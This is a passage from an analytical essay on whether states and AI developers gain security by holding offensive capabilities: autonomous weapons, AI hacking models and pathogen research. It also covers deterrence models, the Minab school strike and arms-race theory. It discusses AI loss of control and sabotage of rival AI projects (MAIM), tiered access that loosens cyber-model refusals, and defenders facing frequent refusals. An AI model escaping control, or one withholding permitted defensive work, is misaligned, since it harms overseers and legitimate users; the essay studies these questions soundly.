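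The Pentagon's directive makes a similar distinction. It requires senior officials to review most autonomous weapons before development and again before use, but it exempts some supervised systems that protect bases and vehicles from sudden or massed attacks by missiles and other equipment.

Offensive weapons have also helped Ukraine defend itself. In June 2025 its security service smuggled 117 drones close to Russian air bases and used them to destroy or damage bombers that had been firing missiles at Ukrainian cities. President Volodymyr Zelensky said each drone had its own pilot. The raid supports holding offensive weapons, but not letting them choose their targets.

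Supporters of autonomous weapons can reply that neither side in Ukraine has faced an opponent with reliable ones. Software that could find camouflaged vehicles across a whole front might change the result. The result might also differ in a war over an ocean, where pilots are farther away and communication links are harder to maintain. This is a good reason to research and test such weapons, but a weaker reason to deploy them before they work. Garfinkel and Dafoe also thought that larger swarms would probably help attackers before they helped defenders, so a country that develops them early may first go through a period when they favor attackers.

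### Deterring an attack

In 1959 the political scientist Glenn Snyder distinguished deterrence by punishment, which threatens retaliation, from deterrence by denial, which convinces the attacker that an attack would probably fail. A missile aimed at the attacker's factories is a means of punishment, while interceptors contribute to denial.

An attack pays when its chance of success times the gain, *pV*, exceeds its cost *c*. If the attacker also has a chance *q* of suffering a punishment that costs it *K*, the attack pays only when

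$$pV > c + qK$$

Denial lowers *p* or raises *c*, and punishment raises *qK*. For *q* to be high, the victim has to know who attacked, be willing to hit back, and still have forces that can do so. Some countries keep missiles on hidden submarines to meet the last condition.

Suppose *V* is 200, *p* is 50%, *c* is 20 and *K* is 300. The victim has a 50% chance of identifying the attacker, a 50% chance of being willing to retaliate and an 80% chance of still being able to, so *q* is 20%. The attacker expects to gain 100 and lose 80, so it attacks. Better detective work that raises the chance of identification to 90% would bring the expected loss to 128 and deter the attack. Better defenses that cut *p* to 30% would also deter it, because the expected gain would fall to 60.

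*K* depends on how much the punishment hurts, and the punishment need not use the same kind of weapon as the attack. The best argument for answering in kind is that a proportionate threat is easier to believe. Few people would expect a government to use nuclear weapons over a drone raid. But most armed forces already have proportionate responses, such as bombing the base that launched the drones, so this argument does little to show that they need autonomous weapons to retaliate.

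### Nixon's renunciation of biological weapons

The United States gave up a whole class of weapons while a rival might still have had them. On November 25, 1969, President Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons, even for retaliation, and limited American work on them to defense. In February 1970 he extended the decision to toxins.

Biological weapons act slowly, depend on the weather and may infect the attacker's own side, so military planners had little use for them. The United States could also answer a biological attack with nuclear weapons. The biologist Matthew Meselson argued that the American program was showing poorer countries a cheap way to kill on a huge scale. He said this hurt the United States more than anyone, because it already had more powerful weapons that few others could afford.

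Nixon treated chemical weapons differently. He promised not to use lethal ones first, but he kept them for retaliation. An army that expects gas has to fight in masks and heavy suits, which slow it down, and the ability to retaliate with gas would force the enemy to wear them too. Retaliation in kind therefore had a military purpose that it lacked for biological weapons. Supporters of autonomous weapons would need to identify a similar purpose that ordinary missiles and piloted drones can't serve.

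The biological weapons precedent has limits. The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention and secretly expanded its own program, so American restraint did not end the threat. The Soviet Union never attacked the United States with those weapons, which is consistent with nuclear deterrence working, but it may never have wanted to. Most countries have no nuclear weapons to deter an attack, and threats of retaliation don't work well against a terrorist group that has no territory or an attacker nobody can identify.

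### Threatening with a cyberweapon

A government can test a nuclear bomb in public without helping anyone defend against it, but a target that sees an exploit demonstrated can patch the flaw. If the government keeps the exploit secret, it can make only a vague threat, which the target may not believe.

The discovery of Stuxnet partly solved this problem for the United States and Israel, because other countries then knew roughly what the two could do, even though the flaws it used were no longer secret. AI may make such reputations easier to build. A state that can quickly find new exploits loses less by revealing one, and published test results, such as those from AISI's Zero Energy trials, show what a model can do without revealing a flaw in any real product. But the same models help the other side patch its software, so the state can't be sure it will have a working exploit when it needs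 one.

Attribution is slow. The American and British governments took almost eight months to publicly blame Russia for NotPetya. The United States then responded with sanctions and later criminal charges against Russian officers. The sanctions and charges may have been too weak to deter much, but neither required the government to have malware of its own.

### Sabotaging AI projects

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang apply deterrence to AI development itself. Hendrycks directs the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time. They argue that a state close to building superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly all intellectual work, would threaten every other state's survival. It might use the system to dominate them, or it might lose control of the system.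 They therefore expect rivals to sabotage the project before it succeeds.

*Superintelligence Strategy* calls this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Rivals would start with spying and covert cyberattacks that spoil training runs. If those failed, they could openly attack the power supply or computers and, as a last resort, bomb the data centers. Knowing this, no state would race for dominance. To make the arrangement more stable, the paper recommends that states explain in advance which actions would provoke which responses, build large data centers away from cities, and accept some inspection of each other's projects.

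Despite the name, this is closer to denial than to punishment, because sabotage is meant to stop the project from succeeding. It also isn't deterrence in kind, since a state could take part with good spies, hackers and missiles even if its own AI was far behind.

Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney replied that the comparison with nuclear weapons is flawed because a nuclear launch is unmistakable, while AI improves gradually and states may disagree about when a rival has gone too far. They also doubted that sabotage would delay a determined state for long. Jason Ross Arnold argued that a state that overestimates a rival's progress may bomb a harmless project, and one that underestimates it may act too late, especially if the important advance is a better algorithm that needs no new building. Hendrycks and Adam Khoja answered that deterrence has worked before with vague red lines and imperfect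 intelligence, and that big AI projects are hard to hide from spies.

That answer is reasonable for the milder forms of sabotage, but much less reassuring for bombing a nuclear-armed state's data centers on the basis of a disputed estimate. The missile gap showed how wrong such estimates can be. The proposal also conflicts with premise 4. A laboratory that protects its models well enough to keep out thieves will also keep out many saboteurs, so the better everyone contains their AI, the less MAIM deters.

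### Escalation at machine speed

Michael Horowitz (2019), in *When Speed Kills*, considers what happens when both sides have autonomous weapons. A country that expects to lose quickly to faster machines has a reason to strike first, or to give its own machines more freedom than it would otherwise want. A supervised drone may differ from an unsupervised one only in its software, so rivals can't easily check how much freedom a machine has and are likely to assume it is unsupervised.

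Automated systems can also react to each other in ways that nobody intended. In May 2010, American share prices fell by about 9% and recovered most of the loss within half an hour, partly because trading programs were responding to one another. Exchanges can halt trading when this happens. Paul Scharre, who worked on the Pentagon's autonomy policy, warns that nobody could call a similar halt in a "flash war" between autonomous weapons. In a wargame that RAND published in 2020, the speed of autonomous systems led to unintended escalation, though a single game with invented events is only suggestive.

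Replacing people with machines can also calm a crisis. In June 2019 Iran shot down an American surveillance drone. President Trump approved a retaliatory strike and then called it off, saying that killing about 150 people would be a disproportionate response to the loss of an unmanned drone. The absence of a crew made restraint easier, but restraint also depended on a person having time to change his mind, which an automatic response would not have allowed.

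Speed also brings errors. Air Force Times cites Pentagon data, first reported in 2024, in which Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, Maven's rate fell below 30%. Current software may be considerably better, but a system that proposes 1,000 targets a day and is right about 99% of them still leaves ten mistakes a day for people to catch.

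### The strike on the school in Minab

On February 28, 2026, the first day of the war, a missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 adults were killed. Other counts are lower, and Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026) reports 123 children killed. On March 11 The New York Times (2026) reported that a preliminary American inquiry had found the United States at fault, and a US official and another source confirmed to The Washington Post (2026) that the strike appeared to be American.

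The building once belonged to a neighboring base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. According to Just Security, an online law and policy journal, it was fenced off from the base between 2013 and 2016 and given bright paint and playgrounds, but the Defense Intelligence Agency still labeled it a military target. The Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* says recent satellite images clearly showed a school.

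Press accounts disagree about AI's role. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) cites former military officials and people familiar with the bombing campaign. They said the base had probably been on a list that people had compiled over decades, and that the military used AI mostly to find unknown or moving targets. Albergotti argues that AI might have prevented the strike, because comparing old and new images or doing a simple internet search would have revealed the school.

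Later reports described a longer chain of failures. Sources told CNN that senior commanders were in a hurry to supply targets at the start of the war, so they bypassed database warnings that intelligence was severely outdated (Cohen, *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*). In September, Bloomberg reported that the Pentagon's investigators also blamed compressed timelines and heavy reliance on AI-enabled systems (Chennamkulath, 2026, *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike*). Some analysts had noticed the changes at the site years earlier, but nobody had entered them in the main targeting database. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* explains that an analyst's note was in a system that didn't share data with the others.

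Accounts also differ on what Maven used Anthropic's model Claude to do. The Decoder cites reports that Claude suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day, while The New York Times wrote that it "does not directly create targets" but helped identify points of interest. Neither account establishes that Claude or Maven suggested the school. Outlook India reports that Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault.

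The Pentagon could settle much of this by publishing its investigation. An officer from outside Central Command, which ran the war, reportedly submitted a first version in April. In July the Associated Press (2026) found that the administration had neither released the findings nor directly accepted blame. The findings were still unpublished in late November, so the public doesn't know whether any software recommended the target, what the people who approved it saw on their screens, or how long they had to look.

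People approved the Minab strike, and several of them could have stopped it, so it is not a case of an autonomous weapon choosing its own target. It is a warning about relying on human approval as a safeguard, because people need accurate information and enough time to judge a target well. Responsibility can also be hard to assign when many people are involved. The analyst who wrote the note, the agency that kept the old label, the commanders who bypassed the warnings and the company that made the software can each blame someone else. A weapon that chose its own targets from the same database would have made the same mistake, with fewer people who could notice it.

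### American policy and the UN talks

The Pentagon's directive permits autonomous weapons but requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't require a person to approve each strike.

On September 30, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would be the military's twelfth combatant command (Peniston, 2026, *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*). A November 30 memo sets goals of having the command partly operational by October 1, 2027, and sending the president a nominee for commander by January 7 (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). Congress must authorize such a command, but according to the memo, Hegseth can delegate existing powers if Congress doesn't act.

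The command's mission is to build large numbers of cheap "unmanned capabilities" and win "the cost exchange". Unmanned weapons include drones with human pilots, so it's unclear from the term how many of the command's weapons will choose their own targets. Hegseth is also trying to buy defenses faster. *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) describes a memo meant to shorten the approval process for weapons that bring down drones.

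Countries have made less progress on international rules. UN Secretary-General António Guterres wanted negotiations on a binding agreement to begin by the end of 2026. That November, parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as mines and blinding lasers, met in Geneva to discuss it. Brazil, Austria and five other countries proposed negotiations. The convention's 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal.

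Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how a plan to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028 was weakened despite support from a clear majority. By 2 a.m. on the last day, the "protocol" had become an "instrument" of uncertain legal force. Russia still objected to the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions", and both had been removed by 3:30. Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, but Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) also attributes the result to American and Russian opposition. The parties agreed only to "elaborate" an instrument by 2028. ABC News reported that Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, still called this a significant achievement.

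A treaty could still allow the weapons that are easiest to justify as defensive. In 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross proposed prohibiting autonomous weapons that target people or behave unpredictably, and restricting where, when and against what other autonomous weapons may be used. Interceptors that shoot down drones could remain legal under such rules. Supporters of a treaty could also negotiate one outside the convention, as countries did for landmines in the 1990s, but the United States and Russia never joined the landmine treaty and would probably stay out of this one.

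## Defenses that do not require holding the weapon

Premise 2 fails wherever another defense reduces harm as much as holding an offensive capability would. The best alternatives work even when no one knows what the attack will be. Some remove whole classes of software flaws, and others block an airborne virus whatever its genes are. Governments and companies can also limit who gets dangerous tools, but some of those plans require an offensive capability.

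### Software with fewer flaws to find

In C and C++, the languages used to write most operating systems and browsers, a small mistake can let a program read or write memory it shouldn't. Google and Microsoft have each traced about 70% of the serious vulnerabilities in major products to such mistakes. Memory-safe languages such as Rust prevent nearly all of them, either by rejecting the faulty program before it runs or by stopping it when the error occurs.

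Google moved to memory-safe languages for new Android code and left most of the old code alone. This was enough because memory-safety flaws are concentrated in recent code, while older code has had years of repairs. These flaws fell from 76% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 to 24% in 2024, and to under 20% in 2025. By late 2025 Android contained about five million lines of Rust. Google knew of one potential memory-safety flaw in them, which it had fixed before release.

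Mythos Preview's discoveries in decades-old code make it less safe to leave old C and C++ in place, but replacing it all would be very expensive. Memory safety also doesn't prevent attacks that use stolen passwords or faulty logic. It might not even have protected OpenBSD from the attack on its 27-year-old flaw. That attack only crashed the machine, and a Rust program may also crash when it tries to use a missing list entry.

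Formal verification can rule out many more errors. The makers of seL4, the small core of an operating system, proved in 2009 that its code does exactly what its specification requires. When DARPA later put seL4 in an unmanned helicopter and gave hired hackers control of one part of its computer, they couldn't break into the rest. But the proof and its tools took about 20 person-years for 8,700 lines of code. At that rate, the Linux kernel's roughly 40 million lines would take about 92,000 person-years. AI should greatly reduce this work, because a computer can check whether the proofs it writes are correct. A proof still covers only what has been specified, and the original seL4 proof didn't cover attackers who learn secrets by timing the hardware.

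Building new software carefully probably protects it more than an attacking model would. But old software will run for decades, and its owners still have to search it for flaws.

### Protection against diseases nobody has seen

An N95 respirator filters out at least 95% of test particles, and it can filter a new virus as well as a known one. Masks protect less in everyday use because people often don't wear them properly. In a trial with about 340,000 adults in rural Bangladesh, free masks and encouragement raised proper use from 13% to 42% and reduced confirmed symptomatic Covid-19 by roughly a tenth. The trial used cloth and surgical masks, and most people still didn't wear them properly, so it is weak evidence about respirators in an outbreak frightening enough for nearly everyone to wear one.

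Cleaner indoor air protects people without their having to do anything. A study of more than 10,000 classrooms in Italy's Marche region found that mechanical ventilation cut students' risk of Covid-19 by at least 74% compared with opening windows, although the study didn't assign ventilation at random. ASHRAE, an American engineering society, published a standard for controlling airborne infection in 2023, but most building owners don't have to follow it.

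Far-ultraviolet lamps kill microbes with light that barely penetrates skin. In a room-sized test chamber in Leeds, five lamps reduced airborne bacteria by about 98%. The lamps produce some ozone, so rooms still need fresh air. Few buildings have the lamps, and large trials in ordinary buildings are scarce.

These measures multiply. Let *R*<sub>0</sub> be the number of people each infected person infects when nobody takes precautions. If cleaner air prevents a share *a* of infections and masks prevent a share *b* of the rest, the number falls to

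$$R = R_0(1-a)(1-b)$$

Suppose *R*<sub>0</sub> is 3, *a* is 40% and *b* is 50%. Then *R* is 0.9, and the outbreak shrinks. If *R*<sub>0</sub> were 6, *R* would be 1.8 and the outbreak would keep growing, though more slowly. Neither measure helps much against a disease that spreads through food or water.

General protection compares well with making a virus to prepare for it. In the earlier example, the laboratory's vaccine saved only 500 lives on average, largely because it had a 10% chance of working against the virus an attacker used. If clean air would save 30% of the same million people from any airborne virus, it would save an expected 3,000 lives without creating a new virus that could escape. Equipping millions of rooms would cost far more than one laboratory project, but it would also reduce ordinary flu every winter.

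Early detection gives the other measures time to work. If infections double every four days, detecting an outbreak 20 days sooner means responding when it is 1/32 the size. Many countries now test wastewater, but mostly for known pathogens. Metagenomic sequencing, which reads all the genetic material in a sample, can reveal a new pathogen. It costs more, and it works only once enough people are infected to leave a trace.

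Screening DNA orders is meant to stop an attack before it starts. It costs little per order, and the companies that have promised to do it hold about 80% of the market, by their industry group's estimate. The rest of the market is one gap, and desktop machines that make DNA are another. Screening can also fail when companies try to do it. In a test approved by the FBI, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ordered disguised pieces of the 1918 flu virus from 38 companies, and 36 shipped them.

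### Choosing which technology comes first

In 2002 the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed differential technological development, the idea that societies should slow down dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones, especially those that reduce the danger from other technologies. He thought societies could rarely stop a technology forever, but that the order in which technologies arrived could still matter a great deal. For example, an engineered virus does less damage if every school already has cheap far-ultraviolet lamps.

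Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, made a related proposal in 2023 called d/acc, short for "defensive acceleration". He favored cleaner air, vaccines and secure software partly because they protect people without giving a government or company more control over them.

The main objection to building only defensive tools is that many tools can't be classified in advance as defensive or offensive. Hacking skill is a clear example. *ExploitBench* (2026), which introduced a test of AI exploit-building, points out that a security team follows the same steps as an attacker, from studying a patch to proving that a bug gives control of the program. Even plainly protective tools can help an aggressor, as the fortified border did when it made a third country readier to use its biological weapons.

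The objection is right about general-purpose AI, but it is weaker for technologies like air filters, which are so much more useful for defense than attack that no one needs to predict every use. Developers can also roughly separate defensive from offensive uses of AI. SecurityWeek reports that Claude Opus 5's safeguards let users look for vulnerabilities in source code but block them from building exploits or searching compiled programs for vulnerabilities. This favors defenders because owners usually have their source code, while attackers often have only the compiled program. The distinction fails for open-source software, where everyone has the source.

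### Giving defenders stronger AI than the public

Differential access means giving vetted defenders stronger or less restricted AI than everyone else. Developers can promote the weakest tools to everyone, limit riskier ones to vetted users, and reserve the most dangerous for a few organizations. The right level of access also depends on the defender. A company that makes an operating system can protect millions of customers with one fix, whereas a small water utility may be in great danger but have nobody who could use the model.

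Anthropic opened an expanded scheme in October 2026. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has three tiers:

| Tier | Main uses | Who can apply | Approved users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Malware analysis, responding to attacks, confirming flaws | Organizations and individuals | No default limit |
| Red Team Access | Building exploits, authorized break-in tests | Organizations | Up to 75 |
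| Specialized Access | Authorized attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organizations | Up to 25 |

Anthropic reviews applications for the top tier with the US government and is moving Project Glasswing members into it. Every tier bans extortion, mass destruction of data and physical damage. Approved firms can also apply to do security work for customers who never prompt the model themselves, which could help organizations that would struggle to qualify for access or to use the model well.

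OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) gives an example of how responses differ across three levels of access. When asked to write an exploit for a published flaw, ordinary GPT-5.5 refused and offered a scanner instead. The version for vetted defenders wrote the exploit but wouldn't run it against a live server. GPT-5.5-Cyber ran it and broke into a test machine.

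*Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) provides the best evidence on whether such access helps. It compares 13 large American firms that had early access to Mythos Preview with firms in China and Russia, which Anthropic excludes. The firms with access disclosed more than twice as many vulnerabilities as before and fixed them just as quickly. The share of their disclosed vulnerabilities that attackers exploited within a month fell by 0.9 percentage points, from 1.4%.

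Much of that fall in the share of disclosed flaws that were exploited comes from the increase in disclosures. If a firm discloses twice as many flaws and attackers exploit the same number, the share halves, and Mosk found no change in the number exploited. The extra disclosures could have helped attackers and didn't, but it isn't clear that they left attackers with fewer flaws to exploit. Anthropic also chose the firms, and the Chinese ones disclose flaws under different rules.

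Other companies may have benefited indirectly. Outside researchers who had worked only on the favored firms' software reported 57% fewer flaws in it after the launch, and about two and a half times as many in other companies' software.

Restricting access mainly hurts defenders whom the developers turn away or haven't yet approved. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported in August that many had been getting frequent refusals. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reported that organizations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for Mythos Preview. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) warns that limiting a model to a small circle narrows its benefits and makes them depend on one company's private decisions. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) adds that foreign governments can lose access they have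 come to rely on. Such dependence is close to the central control that Buterin wanted to avoid.

Differential access still requires the developer to hold an offensive capability and give others access to it, so it also isn't an alternative to holding one. OpenAI's program has moved closer to building one on purpose. In May, the company said it had trained GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to refuse less, not to be much more capable. By August, it was offering defenders "purpose-trained" cybersecurity models through its Daybreak Red tier. *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber* (Riley, 2026) reports that the company rated November's GPT-6 Cyber at Critical, its highest level of cyber risk.

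That step needs its own justification, because the general-purpose GPT-6 Astra already had the same rating. OpenAI says the new model beats Astra on most cyber tasks and found 81 high-severity flaws in Firefox in an early campaign. But Riley also reports that the security company Irregular found the two broadly comparable, except on long, multi-step tasks.

### Turning attacks into defensive tools

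Zhuo and colleagues propose using closed ranges to turn attacks into defensive tools. The ranges would log every command and failure. Developers would use the logs to write patches and tests, and to train agents that only detect attacks, trace their causes and repair the damage. Zhuo and colleagues say developers could safely release such agents, but they don't test this claim.

*Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) tested parts of the plan. Attacking agents succeeded 41–100% of the time on undefended networks and 0–55% of the time against defending agents. On one simulated company network, a small model that an organization can run on its own machines noticed the attacker in about 20 minutes, while the much larger Claude Opus 4.6 took about two hours, so useful defenders don't always need the strongest model. Every attacker that moved between machines used login credentials to do it, and an organization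 can protect those without any attacking AI.

*Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?* (2026) comes closer to what Zhuo and colleagues have in mind. It describes an attacking model and a defending model, both trained from the same open-weight model. Each simulated attack supplied the attacking model with working attack code and the defending model with the signs that would reveal the attack. The paper also explains that closed ranges are useful because published reports rarely include the many failed attempts that came before a success.

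But teaching a model to defend doesn't remove what it already knows about attacking. A defensive model built on a capable programming model starts with that model's hacking skill, and tracing the cause of an attack requires understanding how it worked. Anyone who can download the defensive model can train it further, including for attacks.

Developers could try to remove dangerous knowledge from a model, which researchers call unlearning. *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models* (2026) explains that this is hard because harmful and harmless tasks use the same vocabulary and reasoning, so removing one tends to damage the other. *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026) is more encouraging. It reports that a model got much worse at questions about offensive security and hardly any worse at general computing, though answering questions is very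 different from breaking into a network. The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) concludes that no current method reliably makes a model forget when attackers may have a copy of it. Nobody can certify that a model's knowledge is gone rather than hidden.

The proposal is therefore most convincing for the simplest products. A patch, a test or a rule for spotting one kind of attack contains no general hacking skill, though a patch reveals the flaw it fixes. A capable defending agent is riskier to release, so its developer would do better to offer it as a monitored service. In either case, someone still has to build and guard the attacking AI.

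### Agreements not to build

Countries could also agree not to build a capability, which would leave less to defend against. Each would need a way to check that the others were complying.

Limits on missiles are fairly easy to check, because a missile is too big to carry out of a plant unnoticed and building a new one takes a factory. Under a 1987 treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed 2,692 missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometers. Inspectors watched the destruction, visited bases, and for 13 years stood at the gates of a missile plant in each country.

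Biological laboratories are hard to inspect because the same equipment can make a vaccine or a weapon, and staff can clean it before inspectors arrive. The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors. Its members spent years negotiating an inspection system, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that it wouldn't catch cheats and would expose commercial and biodefense secrets.

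Software is even harder to inspect, because a government can delete an exploit in front of inspectors and secretly keep a copy. Inspectors who examine the exploit closely enough to confirm what it does could also take it home and use it. A software update could turn a permitted drone into a banned autonomous weapon after inspectors leave.

Training a leading AI model requires large numbers of specialized chips, which inspectors could count. In 2023 the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed that these chips occasionally record a fingerprint of the model they are training. The developer would keep a full record of the training run, and inspectors would repeat small parts of it to check that the results matched the fingerprints. Inspectors would also track who owned the chips, so that nobody could hide a large data center.

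If they worked, chip inspections could show whether a country had deliberately trained a large model to hack. They would not be enough to prevent hacking ability, which can come as a by-product of general skill. Limiting that ability would mean restricting general programming skill too, which few governments would accept. Inspectors would also miss someone who gave an existing open-weight model a little extra training, since that takes few chips.

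Countries can instead agree not to use a capability in certain ways. In 2015 the United States and China promised not to hack companies to steal trade secrets for commercial gain. Neither had to give up any tools, and victims could help check compliance by investigating break-ins. Security companies reported fewer Chinese intrusions for a while, but by 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking the promise.

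## How rivals respond

A country that builds weapons for its own protection can't prove that it will never attack with them, so its rivals may build more of their own. The country may then be no safer, despite the expense. The political scientist John Herz named this problem the security dilemma in 1950. Where it applies to AI, premise 3 fails, because building an offensive capability makes the rival's program larger or faster.

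Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, contrasts householders, whose window bars alarm only burglars, with countries, whose navies can protect their own shipping but also raid another country's coast. He quotes a British army memo of 1903 about building a railway near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. If only Britain built one, it would gain a defensive advantage, while if only Russia did, Russia would gain an offensive one. If both did, the advantages would cancel out and Britain would have spent a good deal of money for nothing. The memo favored building but, as Jervis points out, never mentioned that neither country might build. People who say we need offensive AI because a rival will have it often leave out the same possibility.

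### Jervis's four situations

According to Jervis, the security dilemma is worse when attack has the advantage over defense, and when countries can't tell offensive arms from defensive ones. Each condition can be present or absent, which gives four possible situations.

| | Attack has the advantage | Defense has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive and defensive arms look the same | Peaceful countries arm like aggressors and have reason to strike first | Arming alarms rivals, but protects its owner more than it threatens them |
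| Offensive and defensive arms look different | Peaceful countries can avoid alarming each other, but an attack may still succeed | Peaceful countries are safe, and an aggressor's purchases give it away |

Jervis's main example is nuclear missiles. A missile on land could retaliate against cities or destroy the other side's missiles in a first strike, so each superpower had to worry about how many the other built. Missiles on submarines were less accurate and no use for finding other submarines, so each side could build as many as it liked without threatening the other's missiles. But Jervis also noted that a country may have to research anti-submarine weapons to learn whether its own submarines are safe, and a rival can't easily distinguish this research from preparing to hunt its submarines. Threat characterization in biology has the same problem.

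AI hacking tools belong in the top row, because outsiders can't see whether a government fixes the flaws it finds or keeps them. The tools are probably in the left column for now, because attackers can automate their work more freely than defenders. In September, Martin reported that Dave Chismon of the NCSC thought no one had yet worked out how to make autonomous defense safe enough to deploy. If defenders learn to fix most of their flaws before attackers find them, the tools could move to the right column. A government can also make its intentions clearer by reporting flaws for repair, because it gives up the chance to use them.

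Making dangerous pathogens also belongs in the top left, because its legality depends on a purpose nobody can see and vaccines take so long. Clean air and respirators belong in the bottom row. Autonomous weapons are harder to place. An interceptor that can fly only a few miles doesn't threaten a distant city, but a long-range drone might be used for a first strike or a counterattack. Ukraine's success in stopping Russian drones suggests that defense can do well, but Garfinkel and Dafoe expect larger swarms to help attackers first.

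The dilemma also depends on how much a country would lose if it held back and its rival didn't. When the United States debated whether to rush to build a hydrogen bomb, opponents thought the country could survive a temporary Soviet lead. Supporters said that if the Soviet Union got the bomb first, "catastrophe becomes all but certain". A country that can survive being cheated has time to wait for better evidence about its rival. By reducing damage, secure software and clean air also make it less dangerous to hold back from building offensive weapons.

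### Fear or ambition

Jervis distinguished two explanations of why rivals arm. In the spiral model, a rival arms out of fear, so building weapons provokes it. In the deterrence model, the rival hopes to gain something by force, so restraint invites an attack. A single new missile fits either explanation, or a third, that the rival's own generals and arms makers wanted it. The explanations differ more in how they predict the rival will respond when we change course.

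| What we do | A frightened rival | An ambitious rival | A rival driven by its own institutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build more | Builds more | Gives up, or builds more to keep up | Carries on |
| Hold back where the rival can see it | Builds less | Builds more or attacks | Carries on |

Visible restraint is a better test of a rival's motives than a buildup, because an ambitious rival may answer a buildup with its own, just as a fearful one might. But the test is dangerous, and we learn little from it if the rival doesn't believe the restraint is real. Internal records of why leaders decided to arm would help, but historians usually have to wait decades for them.

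*When Does Competition Become Conflict?* (Blagden, 2021) describes a long dispute over whether the kinds of arms a rival buys reveal its intentions. Scholars called defensive realists think a country can show that it is peaceful by buying only defensive arms. Offensive realists reply that an aggressor can pretend to be peaceful and later use the same forces to attack. Blagden agrees that arms are an unreliable signal, but argues that the ease of attack still affects whether a country with a reason to attack does so.

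Even clearly defensive arms may not show that a country is peaceful. Montgomery (2006), in *Breaking out of the Security Dilemma*, argues that when defense has the advantage, all countries want defensive arms, so a peaceful one has to make large concessions to stand out. He thinks countries can reveal their motives without endangering themselves only when offensive and defensive arms look different and neither attack nor defense has the advantage. AI hacking tools don't meet the first condition.

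Jervis didn't think fear explained every rivalry. The historian Francis Gavin recalls in *The Stunning Impact of Bob Jervis* that Jervis wrote an article arguing that the security dilemma did not cause the Cold War.

### Richardson's equations

Lewis Fry Richardson, a British meteorologist and Quaker who drove ambulances in the First World War, described arms races with a pair of equations. Let *x* be one country's arms and *y* its rival's. If the two countries behave alike, their arms change at these rates:

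$$\frac{dx}{dt} = ay - mx + g \qquad\qquad \frac{dy}{dt} = ax - my + g$$

Here *a* is how strongly each country reacts to the other's arms, *m* is how strongly the cost of its own arms holds it back, and *g* is the pressure to arm that would exist even if the rival had nothing, such as a territorial grievance. If both start with the same amount, their arms stop growing at

$$x = y = \frac{g}{m-a}$$

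When *m* and *g* are both 1, each country ends up with 1 unit of arms if neither reacts to the other, 2 if *a* is 0.5, and 10 if *a* is 0.9. If *a* is 1.1, reaction is stronger than restraint and arms grow without limit. Starting from zero, each country then has about 17 units after ten years and almost 1,500 after fifty.

The equations also apply if only one country starts a new program. Suppose our *g* rises from 1 to 2 while our rival's stays at 1.

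| Strength of reaction, *a* | Arms on each side before | Our arms after | Rival's arms after | Our lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 3.3 | 2.7 | 0.7 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 15.3 | 14.7 | 0.5 |

In the second case, we add more than five units of arms to gain a lead of half a unit. If our safety depends only on the lead, the buildup may still be worthwhile. But if it also depends on how many weapons exist, because any of them might leak or start a war, both countries may be worse off.

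Richardson found that his equations closely fitted European military budgets from 1909 to 1913, but five years are too few to confirm a theory. The equations also leave out that governments look ahead, run out of money and sign treaties. They are more useful for asking what would change if a program ended. Companies would train general-purpose AI for profit even without a military rival, so much of the pressure behind the hacking ability that emerges as a by-product belongs in *g*, the term that doesn't depend on a rival's arms. A government program to train AI specifically for attacks is more likely to provoke a similar program elsewhere.

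### The Anglo-German naval race

Germany passed laws in 1898 and 1900 to build a large battle fleet. Its navy minister, Alfred von Tirpitz, thought Britain would avoid a war if it risked losing control of the sea by fighting the German fleet. In 1906 Britain launched HMS *Dreadnought*, which was so much faster and better armed than earlier battleships that it made them obsolete. Britain had more of those older ships than any other country, so Britain also lost much of its lead.

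In 1908 Germany decided to start building four dreadnoughts a year. British officials feared it would have 17, perhaps even 21, by the spring of 1912. Britain first planned to order four in 1909, but ordered eight after a public campaign. Germany had nine in the spring of 1912. When war began in August 1914, Britain had 29 dreadnoughts and Germany had 17, counting the lighter battlecruisers.

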